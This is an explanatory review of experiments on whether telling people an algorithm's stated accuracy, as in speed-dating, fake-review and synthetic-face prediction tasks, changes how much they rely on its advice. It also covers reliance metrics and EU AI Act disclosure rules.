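# Warning Labels and Stated Accuracy: Does Telling People an Algorithm's Error Rate Change How Much They Rely on It?

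## What an accuracy label is and how reliance is measured

An accuracy label is a short statement, next to an algorithm's advice, of how often that advice is right. For example, a person reads about two strangers at a speed-dating event and predicts that one of them will want to see the other again. The algorithm then predicts the opposite, with a label under its prediction: "This algorithm is right 60% of the time." The person can keep the first answer or change it. Researchers have given thousands of people similar tasks involving dates, bail cases, loans, product reviews and chatbots, and have varied the label. They want to know whether the label changes how often people take the advice and whether people's final answers then beat the algorithm's own, since a label can do either without the other.

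To decide whether to follow the algorithm, the person has to compare the stated 60% with their own accuracy, which the screen does not show. Suppose the person usually gets 70% of such predictions right, and their mistakes are unrelated to the algorithm's. Out of 100 cases, the two will differ on 46, with the person right in 28 and the algorithm right in 18, so switching to the algorithm's answer every time would be a mistake. If the person is right only 55% of the time, they will be right in 22 of the cases where the two differ and the algorithm in 27, so switching every time would be slightly better.

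Accuracy is the share of cases that the algorithm gets right, and the error rate is the remainder, here 40%. Neither figure shows which kinds of errors the algorithm makes. If nine in ten speed daters turned their partners down, a program that always answered no would be 90% accurate but useless for finding the daters who said yes.

Developers usually calculate the stated accuracy by running the finished model on held-out data, which are cases they set aside and did not use to build it. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, point out that the cases a model is later used on may look very different. For their speed-dating experiment, they built four models with accuracies of 60%, 70%, 90% and 95% on 500 held-out people, then chose forty cases on which all four made identical predictions, 32 of them right. Each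 label correctly stated its model's accuracy on the 500 people, but was off by at least ten percentage points for the forty cases, where every model was 80% accurate.

How useful a given accuracy is also depends on the number of possible answers. Guessing is right 50% of the time on yes-or-no questions and 33% of the time with three options, so 60% accuracy is a modest improvement in the first case and nearly twice as good as guessing in the second. An adviser who is right 30% of the time on yes-or-no questions is still quite useful, because doing the opposite is right 70% of the time. With three options, rejecting the adviser's choice leaves two others, each with a 35% chance of being right. Both parties to a disagreement can also be wrong when there are three options. Suppose the person who is right 55% of the time faces the 60% algorithm on such questions, and each picks at random among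 the wrong options when wrong. The algorithm is then right in about 47% of their disagreements and the person in 38%, so switching to the algorithm's answer is the better choice, even though that answer is wrong more often than right.

### Four kinds of label

The line in the example is an overall number, the same for every case. Yin and colleagues put it in the instructions and repeated it each time a prediction appeared. A text warning about limits describes where or why the algorithm may go wrong, with or without a figure. The cautions that the Wisconsin Supreme Court ordered for reports with criminal risk scores are of this type. A general notice that errors occur, like the line near a chatbot's text box that the assistant can make mistakes, gives no error rate or specific weakness. A user who already knew that chatbots err learns nothing new from it. Per-case confidence estimates how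 likely the algorithm is to be right on the case at hand, and changes from case to case.

An overall accuracy figure can help someone decide whether to listen to the algorithm in general, but not which of two disagreements to defer on, since the figure is the same for both. Per-case confidence can help with that choice if it is well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the cases marked 80% turn out right. It is less clear whether people use it. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) reports that people followed the advice more when the confidence score was high than when it was low. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, confidence was not a strong predictor of switching, and its effect depended a good deal on the quality of the accompanying explanation. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets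 Accuracy*, tested overall accuracy and per-case confidence together, which is closer to what a real product might display.

European lawmakers have chosen something close to the overall number. Article 13, in the European Commission's edition of the AI Act, requires the instructions for a high-risk system to state the accuracy users can expect, the metrics behind it and any known circumstances that may change it. Article 15 also requires providers to declare accuracy levels in those instructions. Neither duty applies yet, as of December 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set the start at 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and at 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products under Annex I. The instructions are for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, so the person at the screen may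 never see the figure. Under Article 14, though, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept output automatically. How to measure accuracy is still undecided. CERRE's *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High Risk AI Systems* (2025), a report from a Brussels think tank, finds it inherently difficult to write general criteria for so wide a range of uses. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one of the technical standards meant to support the high-risk rules had appeared by then, and it covers quality management.

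### First answer, advice, final answer

Most experiments on labels follow the order of the speed-dating example. The person studies a case and gives a first answer, sees the algorithm's advice, and gives a final answer. Psychologists call this a judge-advisor system, with the person as judge. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of how well people tell good AI advice from bad, and 20 of them used a sequence like this. The first answer lets an experimenter distinguish a person who took the advice from one who would have given the same answer anyway. But few people outside the laboratory write down their own view before they look at the screen, and someone who has just committed to an answer may defend it harder or may have thought about the case more.

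This design gives two measures of reliance. The agreement rate is the share of all final answers that match the algorithm's advice. The switch rate is how often people replace their own first answer with the algorithm's, though experimenters use different denominators to calculate it.

Different measures of reliance can give very different values for the same behavior. Suppose someone answers ten yes-or-no cases before seeing an algorithm's advice. On five cases, the person's answer matches the algorithm's, and both are right on four of these and wrong on one. On the other five they differ, and the person is right on three and the algorithm on two. That gives the person seven right answers and the algorithm six. After seeing the advice, the person switches on two of the five disagreements. Seven of the ten final answers now match the algorithm's, so the agreement rate is 70%. The switch rate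 is 40% if the experimenter divides by the five disagreements and 20% if by all ten cases.

None of these figures reveals whether the two switches were wise:

| What the person does on the five disagreements | Agreement rate | Switch rate, of disagreements | Switch rate, of all cases | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never switches | 50% | 0% | 0% | 70% |
| Switches twice, both times to right advice | 70% | 40% | 20% | 90% |
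| Switches twice, once to right and once to wrong advice | 70% | 40% | 20% | 70% |
| Switches twice, both times to wrong advice | 70% | 40% | 20% | 50% |
| Switches every time | 100% | 100% | 50% | 60% |

Another weakness of the agreement rate is that it counts coincidental agreement. In the top row, a person who ignores the algorithm completely still agrees with it half the time. Real data show the same problem. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, summarise Yin and colleagues' results for people who saw no accuracy figure. About 75% of their final answers matched the algorithm's, but they switched in only 30% of disagreements, so much of the 75% came from people who already agreed with the algorithm. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* treats switching as the stricter measure because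 a switch is a deliberate act. Yin and colleagues count switches as a share of disagreements. So do Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, who argue that reliance is undefined where the two answers were already the same. Dividing by all cases is also legitimate, but the same behaviour can then be reported as 20% in one study and 40% in another that divides by disagreements.

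Many studies ask people how much they trust the algorithm, which is easier than measuring their behaviour. But an accuracy label is meant to change decisions, so decisions are better evidence of its effect. Yin and colleagues had people rate their trust from one to ten at the end of the session, and the ratings rose and fell with stated accuracy much as switching did. In He and colleagues' loan experiments, some people read an analogy explaining what the system's 75% accuracy meant. Where the analogy worked, their reported trust improved a little, but their reliance on the advice and their performance did not change. Raees and Papangelis add that a person may distrust a system and have to rely on it anyway. Asking about beliefs can also change behaviour. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), an experiment on lie detection, switch rates changed when the experimenters asked for people's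 beliefs before the decision to switch.

### When less reliance is an improvement

Judging those decisions requires three benchmarks. Human-alone accuracy is the accuracy of people without advice, or of their first answers. Algorithm-alone accuracy is the accuracy people would have if they accepted every piece of advice. Joint accuracy is the accuracy of the final answers. On yes-or-no questions, it counts the cases where the person and the algorithm were both right from the start, plus the disagreements that the person settled correctly. In the ten-case example, human-alone accuracy is 70%, algorithm-alone accuracy is 60%, and joint accuracy ranges from 50% to 90% depending on which two answers the person changes.

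Studies often report only that people did better with an algorithm's advice than without it, which is a low bar when the algorithm is good. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who had read that the AI was about 76% accurate in the past got 49.8% of answers right after seeing its predictions. This was substantially better than their first answers, but far below what they would probably have scored by copying the AI. The 76% figure came from earlier cases, so the AI may have done better or worse on these. Guo and colleagues use a higher standard, the better of human alone and algorithm alone. If a person and an algorithm together fall short of it, decisions would be better if whichever performs better alone made all of them.

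Over-reliance is following advice that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting advice that is right. Most researchers count both kinds of error case by case. Guo and colleagues object that this count can mislead, because a person who follows a very accurate algorithm on the one occasion it fails has made a sensible choice that turned out badly. They note that this way of counting creates a puzzle in the literature. Groups who do better than people alone but worse than the algorithm seem to follow it too little, yet when researchers tally the mistakes, most of the loss comes from accepting wrong advice. Guo and colleagues' own definition compares how often a person sides with the algorithm when the two disagree to how often an ideal decision-maker with the same information would. This definition is more careful, but it requires a good estimate of what the ideal decision-maker would do.

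A label that makes people follow the algorithm less does not necessarily make them better off. Suppose people disagree with an algorithm on 100 yes-or-no questions, and the algorithm is right on 70. A warning leads them to switch to the algorithm's answer in 20 fewer cases, regardless of whether it is right. On average, they lose 14 right answers and save 6, a net loss of 8. If the algorithm is right on only 30 of the 100, the same warning gains them 8 on average, and at 50 it makes no difference on average. Lower reliance helps only where the rejected advice was worse than the answer the person kept, and an overall accuracy percentage does little to identify those cases.

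People should sometimes follow an algorithm's advice less. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, people who got advice from a poor algorithm, with no information about its quality, tended to end up less accurate than they had been on their own. A cautionary label might not prevent this. *Misplaced Trust* (2020) reports that people followed wrong recommendations on tasks they would otherwise have got right, even when they had information that should have made them trust the recommendations less.

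## Predicting speed dates: stated accuracy against observed accuracy

Much of the later work on accuracy labels builds on three experiments by Yin and colleagues. They preregistered all three, filing their hypotheses and planned tests before collecting any data. They recruited 3,793 people in total through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. These samples were large enough to detect fairly small effects; the average study of reliance on AI has about 309 participants, according to Raees and Papangelis.

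Each person predicted the outcomes of forty real speed-dating events, answering both before and after seeing the algorithm's prediction. For each event they read some facts about a speed dater and the date, such as age and race. They also saw how the speed dater had divided 100 points among six qualities, including attractiveness and sincerity, and how the speed dater had rated the date on each. Nobody learned whether any single answer was right, but after twenty events a screen showed the person's own accuracy so far and the algorithm's. People therefore had only the stated accuracy to go on until the second half, when they had an observed accuracy as well.

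### Identical advice under five labels

The first experiment had 1,994 participants. One group saw no accuracy figure, and the others read that the algorithm was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate. The algorithm's forty predictions were identical in every group, so only the label could explain a difference in how often the groups followed them.

The labels were still true, since each gave a real model's accuracy on the 500 held-out people. The four models, which ranged from a simple set of rules to a neural network, made the same predictions for these forty events.

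Before the feedback screen, people followed the algorithm more often when the stated accuracy was high. Yin and colleagues report that the label accounted for 3.6% of the variation between people in agreement rate (eta squared = 0.036) and 6.1% in switch rate (eta squared = 0.061). Most of the remaining variation was among people who had read the same label.

The effect came almost entirely from the high figures. When Yin and colleagues compared the groups pair by pair, the groups fell into two clusters, with no figure, 60% and 70% in one and 90% and 95% in the other. Of the 39 statistically significant differences, 37 were between a group in the lower cluster and a group in the upper one. Neither 60% nor 70% differed reliably from no figure at all. (The two exceptions were both in switching. One was between 60% and 70% among people on flat pay, so the lower figures were not entirely interchangeable.)

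People who read that the algorithm was right only 60% of the time on yes-or-no questions followed it about as readily as people who were given no figure, so an honest, modest figure may not make people careful. The test could have missed a small difference, since each combination of label and payment had only about 200 people and comparing so many pairs requires a strict test. But a low figure clearly did much less to reduce reliance than a high figure did to increase it.

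One possible reason is that people without a label still form their own view of the algorithm. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, used the same speed-dating task to study how people judge an algorithm they know nothing about. They chose twenty events on which most people confidently gave the same answer, then built three algorithms that agreed with the majority on 40%, 70% or 100% of those events. People relied more on the algorithm afterwards when it had agreed more often with their confident answers, whether or not those answers were right. Yin and colleagues' unlabelled group may have formed a similar impression, perhaps that the algorithm was decent but far from perfect, in which case a label of 60% or 70% would have added little.

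It is also unclear whether the 60% label should have put people off. About 400 people read it, and judging by the counts Yin and colleagues give for a later analysis, only around 40% of them scored above 60% on their own first answers. For the rest, the algorithm would have been at least as good as their own judgement. Research on older kinds of automation, however, gives more reason for caution. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites a threshold of roughly 70% to 75% reliability, below which an aid may leave people worse off than no aid. By that standard, people might have done better to ignore an algorithm labelled 60% accurate, and one labelled 70% was borderline.

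### After people see the algorithm score 80%

At the halfway point, everyone in the first experiment learned that the algorithm had been right on 80% of the first twenty events. The label still had a statistically significant effect in the second half, but eta squared fell to 0.007 for agreement, about a fifth of its earlier value, and to 0.014 for switching, about a quarter. No two groups differed reliably in agreement. Only five pairs of groups differed in switching, and in four of them one group had the 60% label and the other 90% or 95%. The group with the 70% label no longer differed reliably from those with the two highest labels.

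People with the 95% label followed the algorithm more after seeing it score 80%, even though that score might have disappointed them. Agreement rose significantly in all ten combinations of label and payment. Switching rose significantly in seven, and the three where its rise was not significant all had a label of 90% or 95%.

It is debatable whether people were right to give the score so much weight. Twenty cases are a small sample, so an algorithm that is right 80% of the time in the long run still has about a one-in-five chance of getting 14 or fewer right, which might lead a user to reject a good tool. A figure based on 500 cases varies much less by chance, but it describes the developer's cases rather than the user's own. Yin and colleagues accept both points. They think people are probably right to weigh their own experience when test data and real cases differ a lot, and they want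 designers to explain how uncertain a short track record is.

### When the algorithm scores 55% or 100%

The second experiment, with 757 people, tested whether the label would still have an effect if the algorithm scored much worse or much better. Everyone read a stated accuracy of either 60% or 90%. The algorithm then scored 55% in the first half for some people and 100% for others. The 55% and 100% versions used different events, so the researchers could compare labels within each version but could not compare the two versions.

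Before feedback, the 90% label produced more reliance than the 60% label in both versions, and it still did after people saw the algorithm get a perfect score. After they saw it score 55%, barely better than chance, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The p-values were about 0.51 for both agreement and switching, meaning that a gap at least as large as the one observed would be common if the label had no effect.

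The third experiment appears to contradict this. Its 1,042 participants read a stated accuracy of 50% or 90% and saw the algorithm score 55%, 80% or 100% in the first half. In the second half everyone saw the same advice on the same events, so the scores could be compared directly. Observed accuracy clearly affected reliance under both labels, but stated accuracy still affected it too, even among people who had seen the algorithm score only 55%.

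Yin and colleagues suspect that the distance between the labels explains the conflict. The second experiment compared 60% with 90% and the third 50% with 90%, and the effect of a wider gap is easier to detect with samples of this size. The 50% label may also be special because, on a yes-or-no question, it describes an algorithm no better than a coin toss. The experiments also differed in how accurate the advice was after the feedback. It stayed at 55% in the second but rose to 80% in the third. People could not check the answers, but the worse advice may have looked less plausible and hidden the label's effect.

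A later experiment helps to choose between these explanations. Rechkemmer and Yin gave 1,224 people the same kind of speed-dating task, with a stated accuracy of 60% or 90%, a first-half score of 55% or 95% for the algorithm, and a confidence score beside every prediction. The labels were the same as in the second experiment, but the advice in the second half was 80% accurate for everyone, as in the third. Stated accuracy increased switching after feedback only when the algorithm had scored well. Better advice in the second half was therefore not enough to restore the label's effect after a low score, which favours Yin and colleagues' explanation that 50% against 90% is a stronger contrast than 60% against 90%. This experiment also differed from the earlier ones in showing confidence scores, so the question is not quite settled.

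| Experiment | People | Stated accuracy | Observed accuracy | Label affected switching before feedback | Label affected switching after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues, 1 | 1,994 | None, 60%, 70%, 90%, 95% | 80% | Yes | Yes, but less |
| Yin and colleagues, 2 | 757 | 60%, 90% | 55% or 100% | Yes | Only after 100% |
| Yin and colleagues, 3 | 1,042 | 50%, 90% | 55%, 80% or 100% | Not reported | Yes |
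| Rechkemmer and Yin | 1,224 | 60%, 90% | 55% or 95% | Yes | Only after 95% |

Before feedback in Rechkemmer and Yin's experiment, raising the stated accuracy from 60% to 90% increased agreement by 2.9 percentage points and switching by 5.5 points among people whose algorithm was 55% accurate in the first half. The corresponding eta squared values were 0.007 and 0.008, well below those in the 2019 experiment. A smaller effect is not surprising, because there were only two labels and participants also had confidence scores to attend to. For behavior after feedback, Rechkemmer and Yin compared the effects of stated and observed accuracy using Cohen's d, which expresses the difference between group averages in standard deviations. For switching, it was 0.19 for stated accuracy and 0.75 for observed accuracy.

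The main pattern has held up in both follow-ups, although they come from Yin's own research group and use the same task and source of participants. *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces* (2022) offers some support from a different task. People followed a 90% accurate model less when it was labeled 60% accurate, but still more than they followed a model that really was 60% accurate.

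It is less clear how long the influence of an observed score lasts. People in these experiments made forty predictions in one sitting and saw one summary. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that people adjusted their reliance on a chatbot within a few rounds when they learned the right answers. By contrast, *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* reports that people's trust depended on how reliable an aid was at the start and did not track later changes in its reliability, even with immediate feedback. However, that study measured trust with rating scales and did not measure reliance.

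### Ten cents for a right answer

In the first experiment, paying people for correct answers made no significant difference to how often they followed the algorithm, before or after feedback. Every participant received a flat $1.50, and half also received ten cents for every correct final answer. The bonus was meant to address a common objection to online experiments, that participants have no reason to care.

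Payment could still change the effect of the label without changing average reliance. People paid to be right might follow a 95% algorithm more and a 60% algorithm less, and the two changes could cancel out. Yin and colleagues tested whether the label's effect depended on payment, and again found nothing significant.

The bonus was meaningful for this kind of task, since someone who would score 60% alone and 80% by copying the algorithm stood to gain 80 cents from copying. But the stakes were far lower than in a decision about surgery or prison, and participants could earn a bonus but not lose anything. Yin and colleagues warn that stakes might matter for doctors making life-or-death decisions. Higher stakes also usually come with training, time to think and someone to answer to, any of which could change how a person reads a percentage. The experiment shows only that a modest bonus does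 not alter the effect of a label among crowd workers.

### Comparing the algorithm with oneself

Yin and colleagues used data from their first two experiments to investigate why people with a 95% label followed the algorithm more after seeing it score 80%. This analysis was exploratory, so its results are hypotheses for later experiments to test.

They considered three comparisons that people might be making: the algorithm's score with its label, their own score with the label, or their own score with the algorithm's. If people made the first comparison, those with the 90% and 95% labels should have relied on the algorithm less after feedback, but they did not. The other two lead to different predictions for people whose own score was above the label but below the algorithm's 80%. For example, someone who saw a 60% label and scored 70% would seem a better judge than the algorithm if they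 went by its label, but a worse one if they went by its actual score.

The first experiment had 176 such people, and on average they followed the algorithm more after feedback. Among those with the 60% label, the switch rate rose by 15 percentage points with flat pay and by 11 with the bonus. The rises were larger among those with the 70% label, but only 30 people were left in those groups and the results were not significant. People seem to have compared their own score with the algorithm's, and only 3.4% of all participants had matched or beaten it in the first half.

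In the second experiment, some people read that the algorithm was 90% accurate, then saw it score 55%, which was still better than their own score. By the same logic, they should have relied on it more, but their reliance did not change significantly. Perhaps an algorithm that falls so far short of its stated accuracy loses credibility even with people it outperforms.

There are other reasons to be careful with this account. The feedback screen always showed both scores together, so we can't tell what effect the algorithm's score would have had alone. No group went through both halves without feedback, so some of the increase may have come from tiredness or from getting used to the algorithm, although the third experiment does establish that the score itself matters.

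Better evidence comes from an experiment that varied people's skill and kept the label fixed. In *Adapting to the algorithm*, Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022) told students that an aid was right 70% of the time and let them request its advice while they judged which way dots were moving on a screen. Students were right about 95% of the time on the easy displays and did little better than guessing on the hard ones. They requested advice on about 8% of the easy displays and on 30% to 40% of the hard ones, depending on their training. With the same label, then, students' use of the aid varied greatly with how well they could do alone. But showing them summaries of their own performance after each block did not increase requests overall, so a comparison of their accuracy with the aid's cannot be the whole explanation.

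Based on their finding, Yin and colleagues suggest having people try a task alone before they get the algorithm, so that they learn how good they are at it. People often misjudge their own ability, and an accuracy figure is of little use to those who do.

### Did the labels make people more accurate?

In their 2019 paper, Yin and colleagues report how often people followed the algorithm and how much they said they trusted it, but not how many final answers were right under each label. The agreement rates allow only a rough estimate of that number.

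In the first experiment, the high labels probably helped. If people reject good and bad advice equally often, those who agree with this algorithm 75% of the time would be right 65% of the time, and those who agree 85% of the time would be right 71% of the time. Copying it every time would give 80%. Nearly everyone was less accurate than the algorithm, so almost anything that made them follow it more would have raised their scores, even a 95% label that overstated its accuracy on these events by 15 points. In the second experiment, a 90% label increased reliance on advice that was right only 55% of the time, so the likely benefit was small or negative. Whether more reliance was good depended on the events the researchers had chosen, so we can learn little from these results about whether people can use a label well.

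### Older studies of disclosed reliability

Human-factors researchers were telling operators about the reliability of automated aids well before machine learning was common. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) summarise this literature as showing that operators who weren't told an aid's reliability formed unrealistic expectations of it, while those who were told trusted and relied on it more appropriately. Some of these studies varied more than the stated number. In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, Spain and Bliss (2009) gave 41 people an imperfect aid for detecting targets, and varied both its confidence, from 25% to 75%, and whether it was an expert or a novice. People were more willing to comply with a highly confident expert aid, but this result combines the effect of the confidence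 figure with that of the aid's reputation.

Knocton and colleagues' own experiment is useful because it reports accuracy as well as reliance. Seventy people searched sonar images for naval mines with an aid that was right on 83% of images. The aid raised false alarms on 12% of the mine-free images in one block and 24% in another, where the increase was offset by fewer missed mines. Half the participants learned the false-alarm rate beforehand. The other half became more willing to report a mine when the aid gave more false alarms. Those who knew the rate changed their threshold for reporting a mine less, and they trusted the aid more.

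But knowing the rate did not make people better at telling mines from other objects. Across both groups, people were right on 81% and 82% of images with the aid, and on 84% without it in a later block, after some practice. They would have done about as well by copying the aid or by ignoring it. The disclosure may also have misled them. The script gave the false alarm rate as 24% of all trials, but it was 24% of the trials without a mine, or 12% of all trials.

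People may also disregard a figure they understand. Liang and colleagues describe an older experiment by Arkes and colleagues in which participants judged from three grades whether a student had won honours. The participants had a simple rule, to answer yes for two or more A's, and knew that it was right 70% of the time. Some also read that most people cannot beat 70% and that those who try do a lot worse. Most participants still departed from the rule and scored lower than if they had followed it. They departed from it more when they received feedback, the opposite of what happened after the feedback screen in the speed-dating experiment. This may be because the speed-dating participants saw a single summary in which the algorithm nearly always beat them, whereas Arkes and colleagues gave feedback throughout the task, so participants could see each case where the rule failed.

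Liang and colleagues found a milder form of the same resistance. In their second experiment, students could request advice and were right on 61% of the hard displays. They would have been right on about 70% if they had always asked for the advice and followed it. In a third experiment, some students read about this strategy in the instructions. They reached 65%, against 63% for students without the hint, a difference too small to be reliable. Over easy and hard displays together, students in the second experiment averaged 78%, better than the aid's 70%, because they rarely needed it on the easy ones. Much of that success was due to the design, since the aid was wrong 30% of the time even on displays that almost any student could judge correctly. Every student knew the 70% figure, so the experiment cannot show how much of the gain came from knowing it.

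## Fake reviews and fake faces: experiments that misstate the accuracy

In the first speed-dating experiment, every label gave a real model's accuracy on test data. Other researchers have knowingly given people false figures, which lets them keep the advice the same while claiming any accuracy, however low.

Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, and crowd workers had written the fakes for an earlier study. The algorithm, which added up weights for the words in a review, was right on 87% of the 320 held-out reviews in the experiment. Each version of the task had 80 participants from Mechanical Turk, who each judged 20 reviews for five cents per review plus two cents for every right answer.

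The prediction appeared above the review from the start, and people answered only once, so the experiment could measure how often they agreed with the prediction but not how often they switched to it. Some of the agreement is coincidental.

### The true figure

Without any help, people got 51.1% of the reviews right, about what they would get by guessing. They got 61.9% right when they saw the algorithm's prediction, and 74.6% when they were also told, truthfully, that the algorithm was about 87% accurate. If they had copied the algorithm every time, they would have got about 87% right.

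The sentence about accuracy added slightly more than the prediction alone had. It worked mainly by making people follow the algorithm more, whether or not it was right. Agreement with correct predictions rose from 65.1% to 81.1%, and agreement with wrong ones rose from 60.0% to 69.8%. Because the algorithm was seldom wrong, following it more helped overall.

### False claims of 70%, 60% and 50%

Lai and Tan then showed new groups the same predictions with lower accuracy figures. For two more groups, they also restated the percentage as a frequency.

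| What people read about the algorithm's accuracy | Agreement rate | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64.4% | 61.9% |
| 87% (true) | 79.6% | 74.6% |
| 70% | 78.6% | 72.2% |
| 60% | 76.9% | 72.7% |
| 50% | 74.5% | 70.1% |
| 60%, restated as a frequency | 74.3% | 69.6% |
| 50%, restated as a frequency | 66.8% | 65.1% |

Lowering the algorithm's stated accuracy from 87% to 50% reduced people's agreement with it by only five points. People told that it was right half the time still followed it far more than people told nothing about its accuracy.

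This is odd because, with two possible answers, an algorithm that is right 50% of the time provides no information. Someone who believed the figure and ignored the predictions would still have agreed with about half of them by chance. People would reach an agreement rate of 74.5% if they copied the prediction on about half of the reviews and judged the rest for themselves. By the same calculation, people who saw no figure copied it on about 29%.

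Participants who could only guess would have lost no accuracy by copying a coin toss, and they could have skipped the reading. But this gave them no reason to copy it more than an algorithm of unknown quality, which might well be more accurate.

Lai and Tan conclude that any statement of accuracy, high or low, makes people trust the machine more. Perhaps people take a figure as a sign that somebody tested the algorithm and thought the result worth reporting. Another part of their experiment supports this idea. When they highlighted random words in the review, as if those words explained the prediction, agreement rose to 73.4% without any accuracy figure, nearly the same effect as the 50% claim.

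Their other explanation is that people struggle with percentages, and they cite research in which even doctors did. Participants took some account of the stated accuracy, since they agreed with the algorithm slightly less at each step down. But they may not have considered that there were only two possible answers, which makes 50 per cent accuracy no better than guessing, even though it sounds middling.

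People may also have understood the figure but only partly believed it. In support of this, *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports that people who had been told an AI's accuracy rates later gave estimates closer to the truth than people who had not, but their estimates were still lower than the rates they had been told. Lai and Tan's participants had some reason for doubt, because they first practised on three reviews and learned the right answer to each. If the algorithm did well on those three, a claim of 50% would have looked too low. This could explain why reliance fell so little as the stated accuracy fell, but not why people relied on the algorithm more when told it was 50% accurate than when given no figure, because both groups had the same practice.

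### "5 out of 10"

In the frequency versions, Lai and Tan kept the percentage and restated it in plain terms. After the 50% figure, people read "which means that it is correct 5 out of 10 times." Agreement fell from 74.5% to 66.8%, or 7.7 percentage points. Lai and Tan report a drop of about 10%, which is relative to the starting rate. The remaining difference from the group given no figure was not statistically significant.

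The restatement had much less effect on the 60% claim. Agreement fell by only 2.6 points and stayed about ten points above the rate when no accuracy figure was given. Perhaps "5 out of 10" made people recognise a coin toss, while "6 out of 10" didn't remind them of anything as familiar. That would favour the explanation about percentages, at least for the 50% claim, because reliance fell even though the restatement added another number.

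However, Lai and Tan did not test the restatement with 70% or 87%. The longer sentence might lower reliance whatever the number, by making people think about the times the algorithm is wrong. If it also lowered their reliance on an algorithm that was right 87% of the time, it would be a poor way to help them understand the figure.

Frequencies do not generally make people more cautious. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people tend to see "1 in 20" as more likely than "5%", and recommends giving both forms. If that pattern had held here, "correct 5 out of 10 times" would have sounded better than 50%, but the opposite happened. Lai and Tan's sentence still stated how often the algorithm was right. Vicente and Matute's *Warning people about the risk of AI error* made a different change, stating how often the algorithm was wrong in a medical task.

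A later paper, *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (Cao, Liu and Huang, 2024), tested stating an AI's confidence in each case as a frequency. Fifty people judged whether skin lesions were cancerous, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right on 12 of the 15 images. Some participants saw no confidence figure, some saw a percentage, and others read a sentence about 100 similar cases, for instance that the AI would call 72 of them benign and that 51 of those 72 really would be.

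Only the group with the frequency sentence switched more often when the AI was more confident. But they were no better at resisting wrong advice. When the AI was wrong and had contradicted their first answer, they switched in 12 of 21 cases, compared with 8 of 18 among people with no confidence figure, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also didn't rate their own understanding of the confidence information significantly higher than the percentage groups did. With 50 people in four groups, this evidence is weak. The frequency sentence also contained two proportions, while Lai and Tan's had one. Across all the groups, joint accuracy was 67%, compared with 53% for people's first answers and 80% for the AI.

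### The price of distrust

In the review experiment, Lai and Tan told people that the algorithm was 50% accurate, when it was actually right 87% of the time. People learned to distrust it, and joint accuracy fell from 70.1% to 65.1% when the frequency wording "5 out of 10" was added to the claim.

The loss is about what one would expect if people had rejected the algorithm's advice at random. On 100 reviews, agreeing with 7.7 fewer predictions, chosen at random, would lose 6.7 right answers and avoid 1.0 wrong one, a net loss of 5.7. The actual loss was 5.0.

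If the algorithm really had been right half the time, the wording would hardly have affected participants' accuracy, because they were right no more than half the time on their own. Distrust did harm in this experiment because the algorithm's stated accuracy was lower than its true accuracy, so the result is not a reason to avoid explaining a low figure clearly when it is correct.

### Faces: true and false labels on two aids

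*The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces* describes an experiment that varied both an aid's actual accuracy and the accuracy stated on its label, to see how people respond when the two disagree. The 200 participants, in four groups of 50, judged 18 faces without help, then 18 more with an aid's verdict above each picture. A third of the faces were real photographs and the rest were computer-generated. One aid was a real detector with an accuracy of 60%. The other was a list of answers that the researchers had made 90% correct. A line above the picture gave the aid's accuracy as either 60% or 90%, so each aid had a true label for one group and a false label for another. The researchers also had results from people who used the same aids without a label.

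| Real accuracy of the aid | Stated accuracy | Agreement rate | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | None | 55.8% | 60.4% |
| 60% | 60% | 55.7% | 59.6% |
| 60% | 90% | 59.6% | 60.8% |
| 90% | None | 62.8% | 63.2% |
| 90% | 60% | 62.4% | 62.4% |
| 90% | 90% | 65.4% | 65.2% |

People agreed more with both aids when they were labelled 90% accurate. But they still agreed more with the better aid labelled 60% than with the worse aid labelled 90%. The researchers conclude that people can recognise for themselves how good an aid is, whatever its label.

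That conclusion is too strong, because a more accurate aid will agree with people more often even if they never look at it. People were right on about 56% of the faces without help. If they had ignored both aids, and their mistakes were unrelated to the aids' mistakes, they would have agreed with the 90% aid on about 55% of faces and with the 60% aid on about 51%. So roughly four of the six or seven percentage points between the two agreement rates could be coincidence.

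The groups were also small, and the paper gives standard deviations but no significance tests. Judging by the standard deviations, two groups of 50 would have to differ by about five or six points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The labels changed agreement by three to four points, so the effect could be noise, although it went in the same direction for both aids and matches the larger speed-dating experiments.

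Still, people may plausibly have noticed some of the worse aid's errors. Two of the six programs that generated the fake faces were so crude that people spotted at least nine in ten of their images unaided, so they would have noticed if the aid labeled one of these faces real. People identified faces from the best two programs as fake only about a quarter of the time. Lai and Tan's participants had few chances to notice an aid's errors, because they could barely tell a genuine review from a fake one.

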